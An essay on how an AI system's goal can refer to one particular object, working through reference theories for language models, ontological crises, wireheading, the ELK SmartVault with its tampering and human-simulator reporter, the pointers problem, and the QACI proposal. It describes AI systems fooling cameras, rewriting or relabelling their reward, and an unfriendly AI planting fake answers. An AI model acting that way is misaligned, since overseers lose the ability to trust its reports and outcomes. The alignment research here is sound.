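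Izzy is human, though, so we can easily credit him with an intention to use names as other people do. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke's chain requires this intention at every link. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention, like a small child's, might be enough, and they leave open whether language models have one.

Ostertag also argues that history alone cannot determine what a word refers to. Whenever people have used "water" around H2O, they have used it around oxygen too, because H2O contains oxygen. The history explains why "water" doesn't refer to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen. Devitt faced a similar problem: when someone names a stone by pointing at it, the name might refer to just one facet of the stone. His solution was to make reference depend on a general kind as well as causal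 contact. The objection therefore defeats a theory that relies on history alone, but it is weaker against one that also uses a general kind or Lewis's idea of eligibility.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) defends an externalist account of AI systems, on which facts outside a system help determine what its states and outputs are about. It holds that existing externalist accounts are modelled too closely on human beings and need generalising. It describes SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a bank customer called Lucie a credit score of 550. Programmers made the network a credit scorer by training it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With different training data, it could have ended up predicting people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that the network's output is about credit risk because of the causal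 history of its training.

The SmartCredit example can be extended to individuals. SmartCredit receives Lucie's file as a list of about 100,000 numbers. If a stranger's file contained the same numbers, the network would do the same calculation and produce 550 again. That score would be the stranger's only because the bank had entered the stranger's file.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a model's words could refer even if the model belongs to no community and has no intentions. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy descends from a word that the biographer wrote. They call this derivative reference. A program that picks single words at random from its training text also copies each word, so its "Shakespeare" refers too, but its words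 do not form meaningful sentences. They argue that a language model can produce meaningful sentences that nobody has written before, because its output depends on whether its training text was intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

### The internalist rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which explains meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They agree that Luke's sentence is false and about Peano, but only relative to the reader's own model of the world. They argue, in a view they trace to Strawson, that it is people who refer, by using words, and not the words themselves. On their view, a language model cannot refer because it lacks intentions and the mental structures that connect language with the world.

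Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for kinds of things, such as "water". Baggio and Murphy doubt that a causal history could explain "democracy" or "love" in the same way, and they ask what place a model's "here" could refer to. These limits matter little for the vault because the owner can use a name.

They also observe that the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data, and conclude that the difference lies in the reader, who suspects an intention behind only one of them. This seems to confuse how a reader could tell the two apart with what makes them different. If a fault in Luke's phone had produced the sentence at random, an unsuspecting reader would take it for a claim about Peano and would seemingly be mistaken.

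Another of their examples is a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical significance, even if it wrote as well as a model trained on Wikipedia. An externalist can agree, because nothing would connect the ant-trail model's words with Peano. If the two models produced the same sentences but only one model's words referred to Peano, the difference would have to come from the models' histories.

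However, Baggio and Murphy don't want to treat a model's words as empty. If "Peano taught in Bologna" weren't about anyone when a model wrote it, fact-checkers could call it false only under their own interpretation. One solution they suggest is that a model's text can be about Peano even though neither the model nor its words refer to him. That is most of what the owner of A needs. If the model's plan is about A, its success depends on what happens to A, and the owner can check the plan against the vault.

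### A name that the model invents

Derivative reference requires earlier text for the model to copy. To find a case without any, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre, although presumably no earlier text used it for him. In a harder version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it, so both the names and the things they refer to are new. Lederman and Mahowald gave one example of the first task and assumed, without measuring it, that models can do both.

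They look for a person whose intentions could explain how such a name refers, and find a difficulty with each candidate:

- **The people who rate a model's answers during training.** Models without this training could probably do the task nearly as well.
- **The model's creators.** A thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended every reading to stand for a temperature. But one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's words had meaning.
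- **The user who writes the prompt.** A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the reply would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The reader.** This is the option they find most promising, and they credit a version of it to Cappelen and Dever. But a reader can also understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

They suggest that it is simpler to suppose the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Anyone who thinks this theory might be true should therefore count cases like this as evidence that language models have intentions.

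The evidence that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre is weaker than it looks, because parts of the description also fit other people. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee and were guillotined with him, and the best-known pamphlet on behalf of the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who lived until 1836. If the model had settled on Robespierre before it listed the facts, the name plausibly refers to him. If it was only producing likely facts about a revolutionary, the name may not refer to anyone. One could check by repeatedly returning to the same point in the conversation and asking where Marion Starlight was born. Robespierre came from Arras and Saint-Just from Decize, so a mixture of answers would suggest that the model had not settled on either.

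The description that introduces the name "Marion Starlight" mentions France and the Committee, so it is not purely qualitative. Like Le Verrier's description of Neptune, it depends on names that people had already attached to particular things.

### What could make a vector about something

A model that guards a vault acts on its internal states, which are vectors (long lists of numbers). Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what could make these vectors about things in the world. They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding, and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Linking the word "diamond" to a stored image of a diamond is not enough, because the image is another representation. Raftopoulos and Müller made the same point about experience.

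In a later restatement, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that referential grounding requires an internal state to carry information about something, perhaps through a long chain, and that evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying that information was useful. Text-trained models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. To argue that models can meet the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, further training towards norms such as factual accuracy. If a state survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give true answers about Peano, its function is to carry information about Peano.

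Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text is sometimes enough for referential grounding. Their best example is a set of experiments on systems similar to language models, trained on the moves of board games. Researchers found internal states in these systems that encode the position on the board and affect what the system predicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that referential grounding does not require a camera or a body, and that having either is not enough. A robot arm that merely carries out a model's commands does not change what the model's states are about. Training on images, movements and their results together, as is done for some recent robots, can make a difference because it can preserve states that help the robot to act successfully.

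Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the restatement, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they do not think a system needs a mind for its states to be about something. For example, a thermostat's reading is about the temperature of one particular room, even though the thermostat does not understand it.

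The account fits famous individuals better than it fits stone A. Training could have preserved a state about Peano, but A appears nowhere in the training text, and "Alpha" produces a new state when the owner's message arrives. At most, training preserved a general ability to keep track of whatever a new name in a message stands for. This use of the ability would then concern A because of the causal link through the owner's message, just as Lucie's score was hers because the bank had entered her file.

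### A made-up name and a shared one

If the externalists are right, an objective that uses an ordinary name is already causally linked to the object named. "Keep Alpha safe" is about A because of how the owner came to use "Alpha", and no camera has to establish the link. General words have causal histories too, but the history of "diamond" links the word to a kind of stone, not to a particular stone. So if somebody made up the description "the colourless two-carat diamond on a steel shelf" without a stone in mind, it has no causal link to a particular stone. If the owner wrote it while looking at A, then A helped to cause the description, and whether the order is about A depends on how one resolves the dispute between Donnellan and Kripke.

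Suppose the owner types "keep Quellith safe". The order is about A if the owner coined the name for A that morning, even though the model has received no other text connecting the name with a stone, but it is about nothing if the owner typed random letters to test the system. The model receives identical characters in both cases, so it should ask what the owner means. Now suppose the owner first writes "let Quellith be the colourless two-carat diamond with a feather-shaped flaw", having invented the details. The description alone then determines what the name refers to, and coining the name does not connect the description to a particular stone if it had no such connection before.

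Suppose that a famous museum diamond is also named Alpha, and that the training text contains thousands of sentences about it and none about A. The owner's "Alpha" still refers to A. The model's "Alpha" comes from both the owner's message and the training text, and derivative reference offers no obvious way to choose between them. If the model writes "Alpha is on the steel shelf and was cut in Amsterdam", it may have taken the shelf from the owner's message and Amsterdam from the text about the museum diamond. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model trained on the text of many communities may use words whose reference is indeterminate, and think this also happens to people on a smaller scale. A human guard could resolve the ambiguity by intending to use the name as the owner does. A system that sends its guards to the museum has failed to take on the owner's objective, even if the owner's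 message referred unambiguously to A. AI agents have already made a similar mistake by attacking a namesake of a company they had as a target.

An experiment could test whether a model distinguishes between the two stones. Researchers would give it messages about each one and ask for actions that depend on which stone they mean, such as where to send the guards. If they found an internal state that differed between the two cases, they could copy it from one case into the other and see whether the model sent the guards somewhere else. If it did, the model would have separate records for the two stones and would be acting on them. This would not show that either record is about A, because the result could be the same if the researchers had invented both stones.

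## What happens when a goal is tied to an object in the agent's own world model?

An engineer could try to avoid the problems with words by writing the vault system's objective in terms of the system's own world model. If the model contains a record of stone A, the objective can refer to it directly. But the engineer has to find the right record, and that record may vanish or come to stand for something else when the system revises its model as it learns. Alignment researchers use "ontology" for the set of things and states that a model allows for, and "ontological crisis" for a revision that leaves the system's goal undefined.

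### The diamond maximiser

The usual example comes from Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Ontology identification problem*, in which a program with unlimited computing power tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal has an unusually precise definition in terms of carbon atoms and their bonds, but the programmers could still fail to write it down. They may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because something unknown may lie beneath protons and quarks. Arbital calls this the problem of unknown substrate. They may also know exactly what a diamond is but not know how to find one in the program's model, which is the problem of unknown representation.

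The problem of unknown representation is easiest to see in AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory input in response to its actions, and gives the most weight to programs that have predicted that input well. One of these programs may contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the surroundings. But AIXI uses only the program's output, which is a prediction of the next bits from its webcam, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. Its designers can therefore give it a goal about pictures of diamonds, but not about diamonds themselves.

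Suppose the designers allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of 1900. (They must also specify where the program's webcam is in such a universe.) The goal is then easy to write, because each carbon atom appears in the model as an object of type 6 with a list of its neighbours. The program counts the type-6 objects that have four type-6 neighbours.

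If experiments revealed atomic nuclei, a person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and would go on making diamonds. The program can't conclude this, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. It would then try to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do as a result.

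Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of the old goal in the new model. It had no candidate formula for doing this. Rebinding can also require a decision about values. For example, a program that has learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon.

A practical system would encounter the problem long before it discovered new physics. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast idealised agents, which can model their environment in every detail, with agents that are part of the environment they act on. A vault system is part of its environment, so it has to use a simplified model, which it may later replace with a better one. If a software update replaces one record for each stone with one record for each shelf, the record of A is gone, although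 nobody has learned anything new about diamonds. Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that programmers could still avoid such crises by keeping control of the model.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a method for carrying a utility function over from an old model to a new one, for one simple class of models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action, a table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and another table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old model, and the task is to assign numbers to the states of the new one.

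The method has three steps:

1. Look for a translation φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old model. Look for a second translation, ψ, that goes the other way.
2. Choose φ and ψ so that each model can imitate the other. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a program searches for the pair with the smallest total.
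3. Give each new state the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, the new utility function is U∘φ.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten searches matched each end with its counterpart. It matched the second and fourth of the five positions with the second and third of the four, and split the middle position almost equally between those two. The new utility function therefore gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

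### A tie between two stones

The method can fail when the old model has a symmetry, a rearrangement of its states that leaves every probability unchanged. A symmetry brings two of De Blanc's requirements into conflict. He wanted the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, and to match the states one to one when the models have the same structure.

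Suppose the vault system's old model has two states, "A is on the shelf" and "B is on the shelf". The action "lock" leaves the state unchanged, and the action "swap" switches it to the other. The camera reading is "diamond" in both states. The owner wants A, so U is 1 for the first state and 0 for the second. A software update then installs a new model with two states, p and q, that behave exactly as the old ones did.

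Only two translations make the divergence zero. One sends p to A and q to B, and the other sends p to B and q to A. If A is on the shelf in state p and the search returns the second translation, the system will carry out "swap" and guard B. A translation that depended only on structure would have to treat A and B alike, so it would send p to each with probability 1/2, and do the same for q. Both new states would then be worth 1/2, and the system's objective would no longer depend on which stone was on the shelf.

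The objective "a diamond is on the shelf" would have survived the update. It gives both old states the value 1, so either translation produces the same new utility function. Symmetry causes trouble only when a utility function distinguishes between symmetrical states, as a singular objective does when there are duplicates.

De Blanc's corridor avoids the tie because he assumed that the commands and sensor readings keep their labels when the model changes, so moving right still leads to the right-hand end. If the agent could only stay put or step in a random direction, and saw only whether it was at an end, the search could just as well match the right-hand end with the left. The labels distinguish the two ends, as names did for Black's iron spheres. In the vault, a scanner that read a different serial number from each stone would break the tie. So would a rule matching the state at the moment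 of the owner's order in the old model to the state at that moment in the new one. Both remedies rely on something besides the structure of the models.

### Rewarding the camera or rewarding the vault

De Blanc considered defining the goal entirely in terms of sensor readings, which is easier because these don't change when the model does. He rejected this approach because builders care about what the system does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. For example, the system would get the same reward if a photograph of the stone were placed in front of the vault camera as it would for the stone itself.

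Abram Demski distinguished several versions of this problem in a 2017 essay and its sequel, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). The simplest is wireheading, in which a system that predicts and maximises its reward takes control of whatever supplies the reward. One remedy is for the system to judge predicted futures with its current utility function. It then gains nothing from rewriting that function, because the current one would give the resulting future a low score. But if the current function takes camera images as its input, the system can still get a high score by placing a photograph in front of the camera.

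Trainers could show the system examples of a television placed in front of the camera and label them as failures, but they would have to anticipate every trick while the system kept learning new ones. Demski next proposes that the system learn a model of the world by trying to predict well, and that a separate classifier judge states of that model instead of images. A plan that involves a photograph then fails because the predicted state contains no diamond behind the photograph. If the model changes, the trainers refit the classifier so that it still gives the right answers on the original examples.

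This has the same flaw as Yudkowsky's strawberry lesson, where the learner could settle on whatever made somebody press a button. The concept "situations that people recorded and labelled as successes" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended concept. Negative examples can't rule this concept out, because that would require an example labelled as both a success and a failure. A singular objective adds the rival concept "whatever lies on that shelf", and the classifier could switch from one concept to the other each time the trainers refit it.

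Demski tentatively suggested having people judge invented cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody is around to label bridges. This could help with duplicates, which an owner can't tell apart in a photograph. The system could ask, "A thief leaves B on the shelf and walks out with A. Have I succeeded?" The owner can answer because the system has stated which stone is which. This requires the system to describe the states of its model in terms the owner understands, which Demski recognised as a large problem in its own right.

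### The diamond on the monitor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get such descriptions, and it is the original source of this example of a guarded diamond. The report's SmartVault has a predictor, which takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine.

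More cameras would be harder to fool, but a sophisticated enough plan could still fool them all. Christiano and colleagues also thought it dangerous for owners to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own AI system. They instead proposed training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People can train it only on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

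Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and no reliable training example covers that situation. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

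In the report's example of direct translation, a person thinks of the diamond as being "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each position (x, y, z). The translator goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then chooses the matching phrase. This works if the model contains one diamond. If a robber has put diamond B on the pedestal and left with diamond A, two positions contain a diamond. A translator that stops at the pedestal will answer that the diamond is inside the SmartVault, which faithfully reports the predictor's calculations but describes B instead of A.

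Duplicates also weaken the argument that the predictor has the information at all. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera shows afterwards. But if B replaces A out of the camera's view, the camera shows what it would have shown anyway, so the predictor can forecast the video perfectly without keeping any record of the exchange. It needs to model the exchange only if that affects something it has to predict, such as a footprint on the floor.

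*ARC's first technical report*, published by the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. The center later offered prizes for algorithms, received 197 proposals in one round and made 32 awards of $5,000 to $20,000. It has since worked on the more abstract question of how to formalise the presumption that things are independent, which it described as central to its approach.

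### Things that exist only in the owner's model

A direct translator has to translate into human concepts, and those may not match anything. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth represents a person as an agent with a causal model of the world who chooses actions to maximise expected utility. Most of the variables in the model are latent, meaning the agent infers them and never observes them. For example, people infer a tree from the light their eyes register, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in the tree from a video. People's values are mostly about latent variables.

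Wentworth's problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another system's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. An AI system that plans with the person's model may predict badly, but if it plans with its own better model, that model may not contain the things the person values. Observing the person's behaviour won't always identify these correspondences, because a person can value the happiness of strangers whom none of their actions will ever affect. Asking for ratings can also fail. If an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds, they will give low ratings to worlds with mass graves in the news, and the system may learn to prefer killings that nobody reports.

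Wentworth thinks that some latent variables correspond to something in the world, because they help with prediction. For example, trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so somebody who examines one tree learns about others. An alien with a very different model could notice this too.

That answer depends on repetition, so it suits kinds better than individuals such as stone A, which occurs only once. A record of A is useful for prediction because A persists. It will probably be on the same shelf in a minute, and a scratch made today will still be there tomorrow. But a predictor can get nearly all of this benefit from a record of "the stone on this shelf", which still works for prediction if B replaces A unnoticed. A system that learns only the concepts that help it predict may therefore never form the concept of A as an individual, which the owner needs.

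### Three objectives for one vault

Most of the work on these problems concerns kinds, such as diamond, bridges, trees and happiness. Even the SmartVault's designers did not have to say what makes a stone the same one as before, because the vault contains a single diamond. An objective about one particular stone needs a criterion for whether a stone at one time is the same as a stone at another. Three utility functions for the vault handle this differently. Each covers the period from the owner's order, at time 0, to the end of the contract, at time T, and gives 0 if its condition is not met.

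- The end-state function gives 1 if some diamond is in the vault at time T.
- The tracking function gives 1 if the stone in the vault at time T is the continuation of the diamond that was there at time 0.
- The label function gives 1 if the system's record "diamond 1" has the entry "in the vault" at time T.

The table shows what each function gives in four situations. In the first three, B ends up in the vault and A does not.

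| What happens | End state | Tracking | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief swaps the stones, and the system follows both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A thief swaps the stones, and the system doesn't notice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The system gives the label "diamond 1" to B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A jeweller cuts A into two stones, and both stay in the vault | 1 | Depends on the rule for "continuation" | Depends on which stone keeps the record |

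The end-state function permits substitution and can even encourage it. Suppose A is famous and has a 30% chance of being stolen, while B is unknown and has a 1% chance. If the system guards A, the expected value is 0.7. If it sells A and buys B, the expected value is 0.99. The tracking function gives the sale 0, since A is gone. (Its opening description works like Kaplan's "dthat", so it too could pick out the wrong stone.)

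The goal then depends on how "continuation" is defined. An engineer could require the same carbon atoms, an unbroken path through space, or the best match between one update of the model and the next. Suppose the system updates its model once a minute and takes the stone nearest to A's last position to be A. A thief who swaps the stones in 30 seconds, between two updates, will deceive it. If the utility function uses the same rule, a swap between updates counts as a success, so the system could plan one. The best-match rule may be a sensible way to gather evidence about where A is, but the objective needs a stricter rule.

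The model must also be able to express the rule, and an inventory that only counts diamonds cannot. If the model keeps a separate record for each stone but updates those records by the best-match rule, it will predict that a quick swap changes nothing, even when the utility function requires an unbroken path.

The label function, which looks simplest, is ambiguous. It might refer to whichever record has the label at time T. The system could then succeed by renaming a record, which is a small-scale form of wireheading. Demski's remedy applies here, which is for the system to judge each plan by what the label stands for now. The system would then have to predict what will happen to the object it currently calls "diamond 1". This requires its model to track that object over time, so the label function becomes a tracking function with whatever rule the model happens to use.

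Tying the goal to an object in the agent's world model saves the engineer from writing a rule, and a good model may well have a better rule than the engineer could write. But the objective changes whenever the model does. An update that merges the records of A and B makes "diamond 1" refer to two stones, and an update that rebuilds the records from scratch may produce the tie between p and q.

### When there is no such object

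A goal may also concern something that never existed, such as the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's example. Pärnpuu imagines medieval engineers who believe that witches cause disease. They build a machine to eradicate witches and judge its success by the level of disease. The machine will eventually find that killing witches doesn't affect the level of disease. It has no obvious way to turn "witch" into "bacterium", since nothing links the two categories, but it could still work on the disease the engineers wanted to end.

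A singular objective leaves the system fewer alternatives, because no other object is the one the owner asked for. Whether the objective still applies after a mistake about the object depends on how the owner picked it out. Suppose the owner asks the system to protect "my grandmother's diamond", and the stone turns out to be glass. If the owner meant whatever fits the description, there is nothing to protect. If the owner had a certain stone in mind, like the guest in Donnellan's example, the request still refers to that stone, and many owners would want it guarded.

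The designer also has to choose what the utility function gives when the object doesn't exist. The natural choice is the same value, say 0, whatever the system does. Let p be the probability that the object exists, and let V be the expected value of a plan if it does. The expected utility of the plan is then:

p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V

Since p multiplies the value of every plan, it doesn't affect which plan is best. A system that is 99.9% sure that a fire has destroyed A will choose exactly as if it were certain that A had survived, and will use all its resources to search the ruins. Similarly, the diamond maximiser chose its actions for a universe of indivisible atoms, despite all the evidence against one. As Arbital points out, the program behaves the same whether it assigns the other universes zero probability or assigns everything in them the same value.

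Weighing the cost of searching against its expected benefit solves much of this. Suppose A is worth $100,000, a search costs $1,000, and searching raises the chance of recovering A by 50 percentage points if it has survived. If the probability p that A has survived is 0.001, the search is worth $50 and the system should stop, but if p is 0.1, the search is worth $5,000 and the system should go ahead. The owner still has to put a price on A, which an instruction like "keep this diamond safe" does not do.

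### Is reference something a system could follow?

These proposals assume that a word or concept is connected to a thing in the world, and that an AI system could follow the connection to that thing. Some writers on alignment reject this assumption. They argue that people make models to predict the world, including other people. Saying that the owner means A helps predict what the owner will do, say and accept, and there may be no further fact for a system to discover. Having the label "human values" doesn't guarantee that it refers to one thing. Even "tree" is hard to define, since people disagree about whether acorns, seedlings and logs count, and one person may answer differently on different days.

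A defender of Wentworth's approach can reply that a pattern may be real without precise boundaries. The heights of a population can form a cluster with a definite average even if nobody can say which cluster a particular person belongs to. People also learn words like "tree" from a few examples, which would be hard to explain if they weren't already picking out the same pattern.

The objection is weaker for stone A than for human values. A and B are separate pieces of carbon, and which of them left the vault on Monday night doesn't depend on how people model each other. But which facts count does depend on people. If a jeweller recuts A or splits it in two, the history of the carbon is clear, but whether the family diamond has survived depends only on the owner's wishes.

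A system might therefore do without a theory of reference and predict what the owner would count as keeping the diamond safe. Language models are good at working out what people mean by ordinary requests, so some people conclude that the pointers problem has largely gone away. Wentworth would reply that it is not enough for the system to contain a suitable concept, because engineers also need a way to make the system act on that concept rather than a similar one. The problem is still under discussion, and both *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) and *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (August 2026) link to *The Pointers Problem*.

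In the vault example, the close relative is a prediction of what the owner will say on looking at the shelf, and B passes that test as well as A does. The system should instead predict what the owner would say after hearing everything that had happened to both stones. It can do this only if its model contains a separate history for each stone, and the owner can check its answer only with something like the direct translator.

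## Can a mathematical specification locate an object without pointing at it?

A goal tied to a system's own world model can stop referring to its object when the model changes. A few alignment researchers have tried to avoid this by writing the goal entirely in mathematics, so that it means the same thing whatever the system learns. Such a formula has to cover every universe the system might be in and identify the right item in each, without using a word like "this".

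### A program for the universe and a program for the stone

The usual method combines a simplicity prior with a locator program. The prior gives a weight to every computer program that could generate a universe, with shorter programs getting more. In the best-known version, the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit of length halves the weight, so an n-bit program gets about 2^−n. (AIXI uses this prior to predict its sensory input.) The locator reads the universe program's output and extracts one item from it, such as the contents of a memory chip. If the universe program is u bits long and the locator is l bits long, the pair has a weight of 2^−(u+l).

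The locator's length measures how hard it is to single out the item from everything else in that universe. Picking one of a million unremarkable stones takes about 20 bits, but picking the oldest might take fewer, because "oldest" is a short instruction. The laws of physics may fit into a fairly short program, so most of the total length could be the locator, which specifies where the stone is in the program's enormous output.

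Because a locator can use positions in the output, it can distinguish even Black's two iron spheres by which is printed first. But that order comes from the program rather than the universe, since another program of about the same length generates the same universe and prints the spheres in the opposite order. In a universe with many duplicates of stone A, the prior gives the most weight to whichever duplicate is easiest to reach from the start of the output, and there is no particular reason for that duplicate to be A.

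The owner therefore has to supply data that only A's surroundings contain. The formula keeps only the pairs of programs whose output matches that data.

### A thousand random bits

Suppose the owner tosses a coin 1,000 times, saves the results on the vault's computer, and writes the objective "protect the diamond in the building that stores this string", with all 1,000 bits spelled out. Suppose also that the string might turn up in 10^120 other positions, which is about the number of elementary operations that the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 the observable universe can have performed. If the contents of those positions have nothing to do with the coin tosses, each one matches with probability 2^−1000. Since 10^120 is about 2^399, the expected number of accidental matches is about 2^−601, or 10^−181. This holds even if the positions overlap, because expected values add whether or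 not the events are independent.

The string has to be longer than the address of its position. An address among 10^120 positions takes about 399 bits, so a 300-bit string would match about 5 × 10^29 positions by accident.

Deliberate copies are different, because their contents do depend on the coin tosses. If tonight's backup writes the string to a disk at the jeweller's, the objective applies to stone B as well as A. A longer string doesn't help, because a backup program copies a million bits as faithfully as a thousand. A detailed simulation of the vault also copies the string. Even the formula has to contain the string to describe it, so any machine that stores the objective also stores a copy.

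### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Leake and Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, built a whole alignment plan around locating data. They call it the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. The located string marks the place where a question to a human user could have been, and the AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered. The plan runs as follows:

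1. A team collects a large body of data that identifies our world, such as a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and an explanation of the plan.
2. A computer generates a long random string, and the user looks at it straight away. In reality it looks random, so there is nothing to answer. If it had been a readable question, the user would have spent perhaps a week on it and saved an answer.
3. The team collects a second body of newer data and launches the AI.
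4. The AI's goal is a formula that covers every hypothesis about how the universe began and how it develops. A hypothesis gets more weight if simple programs can find both bodies of data and the string in it. The string has to come before the newer data.
5. The formula replaces the string with a question, such as a request for a good scoring of the AI's possible actions, and considers how the altered world would have gone on.
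6. Locators search that future for the user's answer, which the formula treats as a mathematical function that scores actions. After averaging over the hypotheses, the AI outputs the best action it can find and halts.

In a companion explanation, Leake expects this one action to be building and launching a better AI. The user doesn't have to settle everything in a week. The imagined user can answer with a request to ask a further question, and so pass notes from one week to the next. Many parallel weeks can guard against the user being hit by a truck in one of them.

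Replacing a string inside a universe takes two programs. One splits a state of the world into the string and everything else, and the other rejoins them, with either the same string or a new one. For example, in the six-bit world 101100, the splitting program finds the string 11 by reading the third and fourth bits. To insert 01 instead, the joining program produces 100100. The splitting program must then find 01 in this new world, so a program that always returns 11 fails the test.

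A program can still pass this test while reading the wrong bits. It could read the fifth and sixth bits, 00, flip both and return 11, and it would pass because writing 10 in that place makes it return 01. With a string of 1,000 bits, such a program needs a list of which bits to flip, which takes about 1,000 bits. A program that reads the real string needs only an address of about 399 bits, so it gets roughly 2^601 times as much weight. For a related reason, Leake does not let the locators use the identifying data without counting it toward their length, since a program could then return the data as a constant without finding it in the world. The locators may share other information, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the underlying physics, and then each has to add only a date and a range of memory.

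The prior also has to assign weights to moments in time. Leake and Persson weight step n of the computation in proportion to 1/n², so later steps get less weight. At step 10^120, this gives 10^−240. If the weight halved at every step instead, it would be 2^−(10^120) by then, and a universe as old as ours would get almost no weight.

### Why data and not diamonds

To write "diamond" into such a formula, one would have to define diamonds for every possible physics, which is the ontology identification problem again. But a string of bits is the same string whether a computer is made of indivisible atoms or of quantum fields. One can also calculate the probability of an accidental match, which nobody can do for "strawberry". Orthogonal's researchers considered maximising diamonds a harder problem than alignment. With QACI, they leave the hard concepts to the user. An owner who wants A kept safe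 can take that into account when answering, so the formula doesn't have to mention diamonds.

Some difficulty remains, because physics contains voltages and magnetic fields, not bits, and something has to translate between them. In QACI the locators do this, and the prior favours simple translations. This is a reasonable bet because, while nobody designed strawberries to be easy to define, engineers do design computers so that a simple rule connects voltages with bits.

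### Finding the wrong string

Leake distinguishes two ways the formula could pick out the wrong data. A naive mislocation is a match at some random place, and Leake hopes that the effects of many such matches will average out. An adversarial mislocation is caused by someone who wants to control the result. For example, an unfriendly AI could fill its surroundings with fake answers so that the formula might count those instead of the user's.

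Leake and Persson have several defences. For any given locator, the formula counts only the matching world-states that are closest in time, so it counts the user's own answer rather than a fake one from a later century. Each answer also carries a signature, a long string computed from a seed. Computing the signature has to be infeasible for the AI but feasible for people, who might have a quantum computer when the AI does not. The time rule also excludes an ordinary backup, provided the same locator would find both copies and the backup is the later one. It does not exclude a simulation that reproduces the whole sequence of events, including its timing.

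Accidental matches are also a bigger problem than the figure of 2^−601 suggests, because that figure assumes a single history of the universe. Leake and Persson's hypotheses can include all the branches of a quantum universe. If a quantum process generated the string, the user's computer holds this string in only one in 2^1000 branches, and the same is true of any other store of 1,000 random bits. So someone elsewhere who generates a million random strings produces this one, across all the branches, a million times as often as the user does. A random string distinguishes places within one history but carries no information about which random source produced it.

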